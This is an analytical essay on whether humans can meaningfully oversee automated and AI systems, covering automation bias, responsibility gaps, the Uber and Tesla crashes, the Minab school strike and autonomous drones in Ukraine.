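The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the task force judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But 18 percent of all engagements were against the two friendly aircraft, a rate that a report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* lists the laboratory team's two main recommendations, which were to redesign the automation so that operators have effective control and to reconsider how much expertise crews need. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator oversight.

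The investigators responded to a failure of human supervision by asking for more supervision. This makes sense only if the crew also gets better information and training, because a crew with more authority but the same screen, training and three minutes would probably have fired too.

Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

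### Do the rules ask for something people cannot do?

Many governments rely on human supervision as a legal safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. They covered algorithms used, for example, to assess defendants or to help decide which families child-welfare workers investigate. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

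Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. The policies may also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it should not use at all. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Green does not want algorithms to decide alone.

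Green's evidence predates today's AI systems, and "cannot" is too strong as a general rule, since the people identifying birds improved on a fairly good machine. But Green is right that an organization should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The EU's AI Act in effect requires a bank to warn its clerks about automation bias, but the warning does not make them immune to it. The bank should measure how many of the software's mistakes its clerks catch before it relies on them.

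### What training and design can repair

The most encouraging evidence on training comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In 2025, 236 cadets took Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test, and Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also, sensibly, switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

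This comparison does not prove that training works, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets also took the test three years later and did better in practice, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in how often the two groups rejected correct advice. But judging by the number of rounds, this count seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it may be a poor measure of distrust.

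Operators also train themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 safety drivers in automated test cars, who learned to steer or brake before the car reached a situation it handled badly and shared what they learned. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat this human variability as a fault, although procedures and automation would rarely work without it. But drivers who compensate for a car's defects can also hide them from its manufacturer.

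Better displays have had mixed results. The shared steering wheel, in effect a display that drivers can feel, seems to have helped them react. Explanations of an AI's advice made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but this result is exploratory and does not mean that they outperformed the AI.

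Another remedy, known as cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) warns that many such remedies still depend on users' self-awareness.

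Independent human opinions can be valuable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave better results than either alone because people and machines made different errors. But the researchers combined separate answers, so nobody could overrule the machine. The study is therefore better evidence for asking a doctor for an independent opinion than for giving that doctor a veto.

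Forcing people to think takes time, which conflicts with another remedy, reducing their workload. The clerk who checks 400 loan rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If forming an independent opinion takes ten minutes, the clerk can check only 48, and the bank must hire more clerks or check only a sample. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

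Dividing the work may avoid some of this duplication. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments. A bank could let software verify incomes and have clerks judge unusual circumstances. The clerks would then make their own decisions rather than supervise the software, and someone would still have to find out when it got an income wrong.

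### An experiment that could settle it

These studies do not show how often a trained, well-equipped and unhurried operator would catch a mistake by a machine that is nearly always right. The Delft car failed on every drive, and Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong about half the time. A good machine may make one serious error in thousands of decisions, so its operator has much less reason to expect one.

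A better experiment would vary how rare the errors are. Researchers could recruit people who already do the work, such as loan clerks or staff who approve software agents' actions, and randomly assign them either an ordinary system or the best available combination of training, display, light workload and a requirement to judge each case before seeing the machine's answer. They would plant errors in one of every 10, 100 or 1,000 machine decisions, including kinds of error that the training had not covered. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The researchers would also need to test the machine alone and people alone.

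The researchers would have to count the correct decisions that operators overturned as well as the errors they caught. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and the operator catches seven of the errors. If the operator also overturns more than seven of the 9,990 correct decisions, the machine would have made fewer mistakes alone. But if a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless override, the operator can overturn up to 700 correct decisions before the veto does more harm than good. So the same catch rate could justify a veto over drops near a footpath but not over hotel reviews.

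A large bank or a regulator could afford to run this test. Distinguishing a catch rate of 70 percent from one of 50 percent takes roughly 90 planted errors per group. At one error in 1,000 decisions, each group would have to check 90,000 decisions, which 30 clerks checking 400 a day could finish in eight working days. The test would take longer if the clerks worked more slowly and carefully, or if it had to allow for differences between them, but it would still be affordable.

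If operators with the better system caught nearly as large a share of errors when the machine erred once in 1,000 cases as when it erred once in 10, effective supervision would depend mainly on money and staff. If the catch rate collapsed with both systems, better screens and courses would not be enough to make a person a reliable last check on a machine that rarely errs. People would then have to exert most of their control earlier, by testing the machine and limiting what it may do.

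## Disputed point: does blame fall on those who had control

If people control a machine mainly by testing and limiting it in advance, whoever is on duty when it does harm may have had little power to prevent that harm. Some philosophers conclude that nobody deserves the blame for certain harms. Others expect people to blame the wrong person anyway.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Three years later, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Their reasoning, combined, goes like this:

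1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have known enough to foresee it.
2. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from data and experience, so its makers and operators cannot always predict or control what it does.
3. It will therefore cause some harms that no maker or operator could have foreseen or controlled.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that a responsible agent must be capable of being punished, and nothing anyone does to a machine makes it suffer.
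5. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

Matthias thought society would have to face this gap because giving up learning machines was unrealistic. Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion for war. He argued that an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for wrongful deaths, so it should not use weapons that make this impossible. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control and are too young to bear full responsibility.

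The argument depends on how much people must foresee to be responsible for a harm. The maker of a learning machine can test it and measure how often it goes wrong, but Matthias is right that the maker usually can't predict when the next error will come or what it will look like. Still, people are often responsible for harms they could not predict in detail. For example, someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for hitting a passer-by, even without knowing which one they would hit.

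### Responsibility for taking the risk

Johannes Himmelreich makes a reply of this kind in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. The weapon is where it is because a commander sent it there, and he argues that being in command can be enough for moral responsibility, even if the commander never chooses a target. The same reasoning applies to designers who release a weapon knowing how it tends to fail.

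Suppose tests show that the tank-hunting drone mistakes one bus in 500 for a tank. A commander sends it after a single tank on a road where it will encounter about 25 buses, so the chance that it destroys a bus is about 5 percent. If it hits one, the commander could not have known which bus it would be, but knowingly took a large risk with other people's lives for a small gain.

The case changes if the road is nearly empty, the drone will probably encounter one bus at most, and the tank is shelling a town. The risk is then about 0.2 percent, and a careful commander might reasonably accept it. If the drone still hits a bus, it is hard to find anyone who did wrong. This looks like a real responsibility gap, but a familiar one, since people already call it an accident when the brakes of a well-maintained lorry fail.

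The bus passengers' families still bear losses. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap, where nobody had the robust control that would justify blame, from a liability gap, where the victims are left to bear the cost. A government can close the liability gap without blaming anyone, as Britain does by generally requiring a self-driving car's insurer to pay the victim first.

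Matthias's argument now applies only to errors that thorough testing gave no hint of. Such errors do happen, but each is unforeseen only the first time. After a drone hits the first bus, the army and the manufacturer know about the fault, and the next commander who sends the same drone down a busy road cannot plead ignorance.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and denies that technology creates any special gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a practice that people can adapt to new kinds of case, and that includes asking for reasons and demanding better conduct as well as punishing. People already divide responsibility when a bridge collapses and no single engineer, inspector or contractor controlled the outcome. In most accidents with autonomous machines, too, no one person controlled the outcome. But although investigators can examine a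 broken beam, they may never learn why a neural network mistook a bus for a tank. They would then struggle to tell how much of the fault lies with the people who trained it.

### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped develop the tracing condition, and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the debate treats several distinct problems as one. They identified four gaps, which Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) summarise in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*. The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap may do nothing to close another.

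| Gap | What goes wrong | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can legitimately take the blame for a harm | Duties fixed in advance, so that neglecting them is a fault |
| Moral accountability | People become less able to explain their own behaviour to each other | Software whose advice its users can understand |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision | Published reasons and records |
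| Active responsibility | Designers and users are not aware of their obligations, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them | Training, time and incentives |

If a court fined an army contractor for the destroyed bus, for instance, it would have found someone culpable, but the public might still never learn why the army had sent the drone down that road.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more about how people are chosen for blame than about a shortage of people to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash so that the people inside survive. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

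One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots did make the fatal mistakes, but much of the public discussion considered only those mistakes. Elish wanted people to also consider the design and the years of automated flying that had left the crew unprepared.

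The operator attracts blame because there is usually one name in the log and perhaps a video of the crucial seconds, while the decisions that put the operator in that position may be spread over years of meetings. A company also has a financial reason to describe an accident as human error.

Matthias's account of who deserves blame is compatible with Elish's account of who gets it. A responsibility gap may even help create a moral crumple zone, if people find no one who deserves the blame and instead blame whoever was nearest.

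### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reported in November 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings and never identified her as one. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was coming. It then waited one second before responding, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. They had also set the Volvo's own emergency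 braking to turn off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, she knew what her job was and had working brakes. It would therefore be wrong to call her a pure crumple zone.

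Uber had more ways to prevent the crash than Vasquez, its driver, did. The company had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the videos, and did little to counter their inattention. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

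In 2019 prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging Uber. The following year they charged Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges over the crash, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber still reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and suspended its road tests for months.

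The driver deserved some of the blame, but replacing her would only have put another driver alone at night on the same dull road. Before it resumed testing, the company put a second person back in the car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay, all of which it could have done before the crash.

### The Tesla verdict

A civil jury can divide the fault, which the Arizona prosecutors could not do. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

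Both McGee and Tesla had some control. McGee could have kept looking at the road, and Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking by itself. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing encouraged people to trust the system too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

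The division of fault seems reasonable, because McGee had more control in the last few seconds, while Tesla had more influence over how often drivers would get into such situations. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, and punitive damages brought the total award to about $329 million. Tesla was to pay 74 percent of that total, although it bore a third of the fault. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla's larger share is defensible if punitive damages are meant to change a company's behaviour, because Tesla can alter every car it sells, while McGee could alter only his own driving.

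The verdict may still be overturned on appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, as IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to roughly $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public record of a ruling on the appeal.

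One verdict is also weak evidence of how blame usually falls, because Tesla has settled most such cases shortly before trial. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. IT之家 reports that the terms are confidential, so nobody outside the case can compare what Tesla paid with the harm it could have prevented.

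### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Two US officials told Turse (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe this.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and put the total at no more than 168, according to AP (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, 182 in all, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Turse's report in March gave at least 175, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156. Airwars' list is probably the most reliable minimum, because other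 researchers can check the names.

The school had been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base until about ten years earlier, when it was fenced off and converted. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), Chinese broadcaster CCTV's account of US press reports, says a US analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Another defence agency later gave the old coordinates to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, and the people preparing targets did not know the building was a school.

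Accounts differ on AI's part in the Minab school strike. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and select targets. CCTV reports that some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. But three sources told CNN that the platform for preparing targets contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

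Who is to blame depends on which version is true. If staff saw warnings and dismissed them, they had control and used it badly, perhaps under pressure from a plan that struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. If they were waiting for a warning that the software was never designed to give, the fault lies more with whoever let them believe it would come. The software did not select the school against anyone's wishes in either version.

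Senior leaders had some control too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that US forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) includes reduced staffing among the causes that an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found.

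Many people could have prevented the Minab strike, so each can blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Minab therefore isn't a good example of Matthias's responsibility gap, especially as somebody had recognised the danger seven years earlier. It is not yet a crumple zone either, because there is no public sign that anyone has been singled out for blame.

Secrecy makes that easier. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would not publish them before the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, they were still unpublished on 26 November, and there was no public record of their release as of 5 December. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility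 within a month, although it later decided not to punish anyone.

### What command responsibility can reach

Under the law of war's doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit, even if the superior was not present. According to *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021), the test is whether the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent, report or punish them. Commanders must also seek out information that is reasonably available, so they cannot avoid liability by not asking. The doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilian leaders of the armed forces.

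Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. It seems ideal for autonomous weapons because it is based on authority over a whole operation rather than on who fired, but a drone cannot commit a crime. If a software fault causes a drone to destroy a bus, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

The "should have known" standard allows a superior to be held responsible for a subordinate's crime without having known about it, but it does not make a subordinate's honest mistake a crime. If the people who prepared the Minab target sincerely believed it was a naval building, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that any of them committed a war crime. A general who should have known about the disconnected databases would then escape command responsibility, however careless the general had been.

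A commander can also be directly guilty of a war crime, for example by sending out a weapon that the commander knows cannot tell tanks from buses. Guilt depends on the commander's own state of mind, and while knowledge would usually be enough, ordinary carelessness would not. Courts have differed over whether recklessness, which falls between the two, is enough. Recklessness might include ignoring repeated warnings that a target's file was years old.

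A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) adds that the mission thought US forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. US forces could still have been mistaken about what the building was. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so a trial there is unlikely.

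Breaking the law of war does not always make an individual a criminal. A state must take all feasible precautions to check its targets, and if its forces fail to do so, the state is responsible whether or not anyone goes to prison. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) takes this view of Minab, saying the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Armies can also discipline members who neglect their duties. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying that none had known it was a hospital.

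Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that command responsibility can still work for autonomous weapons if they are designed so that commanders can understand a weapon's limits, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. Commanders' existing duties to train their forces and investigate possible violations would then provide accountability even for an action that nobody foresaw.

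This is a sensible list for designers, and the ability to investigate is what engineers are most likely to neglect. But it relies on armed forces to examine their own failures honestly and act on the results, and at Minab the command that ordered the investigation has had the results since April. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, under what she called a "war tort", without anyone having to prove a crime. That would help the families more reliably than a prosecution, though a government can pay compensation without changing anything.

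### Records that would show whether blame follows control

The Uber, Tesla and Minab cases became famous partly because they were unusual, so they cannot show which problem is most common. Researchers would need records of many incidents, including those that led to no charge or lawsuit. For each incident, they would need to know who could have changed the outcome, what those people knew, how long they had to act, and who lost a job, went to court or paid.

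Existing records cover parts of this. Since 2021, US regulators have required carmakers to report many crashes in which automation was in use shortly before the crash. Those reports do not record who was later blamed. Court files do, but they leave out most cases that end in a confidential settlement. Companies may also be slow to produce evidence. In the Key Largo case, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find them.

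With better records, a panel of engineers could rate how much control each person and organisation had, without knowing who was punished. Other researchers would list the penalties and compare them with the ratings. If Matthias's gap is common, the panel will often find nobody who could have prevented the harm. If Elish is right, operators with low ratings will have received heavy penalties. If many incidents resemble Minab, the comparison will show many people with some control and hardly any penalties. The panel should also rate cases that ended harmlessly, because people who know a disaster happened tend to think it was easy to foresee.

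Military records are the hardest to get. The database of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would help if people outside the Pentagon could use it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the results afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decided.

A few facts would settle much of the argument about Minab. Investigators could publish the date of the last picture anyone examined and whether the analyst's 2019 note reached the people preparing targets. They could also say whether a warning appeared on someone's screen, who dismissed it and how long that person had to decide. An officer who had an hour and dismissed a clear warning would deserve much of the blame, but more of it would belong to whoever set the pace if the officer had only thirty seconds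 and hundreds of other targets waiting.

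## Disputed point: what the requirement costs in speed, scale and lost communications

People who say that real operator authority is becoming too difficult to maintain point to weapons that act faster than anyone can decide, radio links that fail, and more machines than the available staff can direct. They often don't distinguish time pressure caused by the enemy from time pressure caused by understaffing. An officer may have only thirty seconds for each target because the enemy is about to move, or because headquarters assigned too few officers. Hiring more people can relieve a staff shortage and some kinds of delay, but it will not restore a jammed link.

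### Fast missiles and slow drones

The argument from speed is sound for fast missiles, which is why US policy exempts supervised local defence from senior review. But most of what Russia fires at Ukrainian cities is slower. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so it takes nearly seven minutes to cover 20 kilometres.

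That leaves time for a person to choose. In June 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported a combat trial of an interceptor drone in the Kharkiv region. The operator picks a target on a screen with one click, and the drone launches, flies to the Shahed, recognises it and homes in. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the technology automated 95 percent of the interception. If an operator needs ten seconds to check that a symbol is not a friendly aircraft, one person could approve about 40 interceptions in those seven minutes. The real limit would be lower because the interceptors need time to fly, but a second operator would double it.

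Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need people only at the last step. If that step is the decision to attack, it is the right one to leave to people.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Breaking Defense reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that US forces had used the Maven targeting software for 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

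The Army has aimed higher. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study's "ultimate goal" of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Not all of those decisions would be strikes.

The time available for each decision depends as much on the number of people as on the pace:

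| Pace | One person deciding everything | 20 people sharing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 300 targets a day | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 96 minutes |
| 500 targets a day | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The right-hand column assumes 20 people on duty at all times, which would take about 60 people in eight-hour shifts. On the war's first day, an approver could have had 86 seconds or half an hour for each target, depending on how many were on duty. The rate alone does not show how closely anyone examined the targets, and there is no public figure for how many approvers there were.

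Many of the first day's targets also came from a list that Central Command had kept for years, so people could have examined them long before the war. This makes the figure of 1,000 less alarming, but an old review can be out of date, as it was for the school in Minab.

Armies also choose how many people to assign. In exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the efficiency of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a staff of 2,000 could put two hours of work into each decision, while a staff of 20 could put in 72 seconds, the same as the bank clerk checking loan rejections. Much of the old cell's work was collecting and copying data, and those jobs don't need to be restored. But an army that cuts every job the software replaces has chosen not to move any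 of those people to checking decisions.

Defense One (2026) lists the steps that Maven helps speed up. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the results into orders for particular units. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that AI can do hours or days of this work in seconds.

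Faster preparation makes human review seem slower, even when the review takes no longer than before. Suppose analysts spend six hours assembling a file and a reviewer then spends 30 minutes on it, or 8 percent of the total time. If software cuts the six hours to a few seconds, the same 30 minutes becomes almost the entire delay, and a commander in a hurry will try to shorten it.

The value of the 30 minutes depends on the target. A headquarters building will still be there afterwards, but a mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away. Iran's drone and missile launches fell rapidly after the first four days, and a slower campaign might have left more launchers able to fire at the Gulf states. An army could reserve hurried approvals for mobile targets and give the others a full review, much of it before the first strike.

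Officers supposedly review every target before anyone orders a strike, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a fear that they rely too much on the system. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The witnesses may well be right, but a shorter queue and a second source of information would help the reviewer more than removing the review.

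### When the link fails

Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to a person who flies them, identifies the target and decides to attack. CSIS calls this link a "tether" and the drones' critical weakness. An enemy can jam it by drowning out the signal, and hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can also break it. A drone that loses the link usually drifts off course or crashes.

The effect on operator authority depends on whether the link fails before or after someone has chosen the target. Suppose a pilot picks out an army truck from 500 metres away and the drone's camera locks on to it. Even if a jammer on the truck then cuts the link, the drone can follow the image and hit the truck 20 seconds later. The pilot can no longer call off the attack in those 20 seconds, which would matter if a civilian ran up to the truck. But artillery crews accept a similar loss of control, since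 they cannot call back a shell after firing it.

A drone takes 24 minutes to fly 40 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour. If the link fails early in the flight and the drone has to find a target for itself, the operator will not have seen what it attacks. The operator can only choose a type of target and an area before launch.

Both sides in Ukraine also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, so these drones work well for short flights to the front line but poorly for raids far behind it.

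Until recently, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, after an operator had chosen the target. This comes from *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile news site Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. In two reported incidents, the use of machine vision went beyond this.

The first was a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, which became public in June 2026, about two years after it took place. Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode in which AI attacked anything it found in a set area. According to InternetUA, pilots later sent other drones to look, and their footage showed a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy's company inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

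This is first-hand testimony that somebody launched such drones. It is weaker evidence of what the drones did, because the deaths are inferred from pictures taken afterwards, at a front line where soldiers were dying from many causes. It also does not show what the drones detected, whether the men were wounded or surrendering, or whether human pilots would have done better.

The second incident was a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage and concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer, which costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*,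 notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets. The Russians had not encrypted the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so the specialists could read its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the targets it had been trained to attack.

They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it chose its own final target, such as a propane tank. The physical evidence for this is much better than for the Bakhmut test, although it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. The newspaper's reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

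The drone also probably did not select these people as targets. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the software made the final choice of target, but a flying error caused the deaths. A person had still chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and that choice needs a justification whether a person or the software picked the tank.

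The drone's designers may have left out the antenna because of jamming, but without one the drone cannot receive an order to stop even where nobody is jamming. A drone that uses a communications link while the link works, and follows preset limits when it fails, is just as resistant to jamming and leaves the operator more control. An antenna adds cost and weight, and transmitting makes a drone easier to detect, but a drone can receive a stop order without transmitting.

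Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone has lost contact, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability, and that nobody can verify what the drone saw. The first claim is mostly right, but the second is too strong, since investigators recovered a good deal from the Zaporizhzhia drones. They could do so only because some had failed to explode, though, and the investigators belonged to the other side. An army that wanted to answer for its own autonomous drones would need a recording system that didn't depend on recovering unexploded wreckage.

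It is hard to say how common such weapons are, partly because people use "fully autonomous" loosely. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and works out everything else, and names Russia's V2U as the closest. A few pages later, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The Zaporizhzhia drone would meet only the looser description.

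Ukraine's position is also unsettled. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that its soldiers say people still decide whether to attack. Yet Fedorov says Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

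### More drones than people

CSIS estimates that one strike by a small piloted drone takes three to six people. A pilot flies the drone, an operator monitors its sensors and enemy jamming, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. Because Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, CSIS concludes that software is "the only way out".

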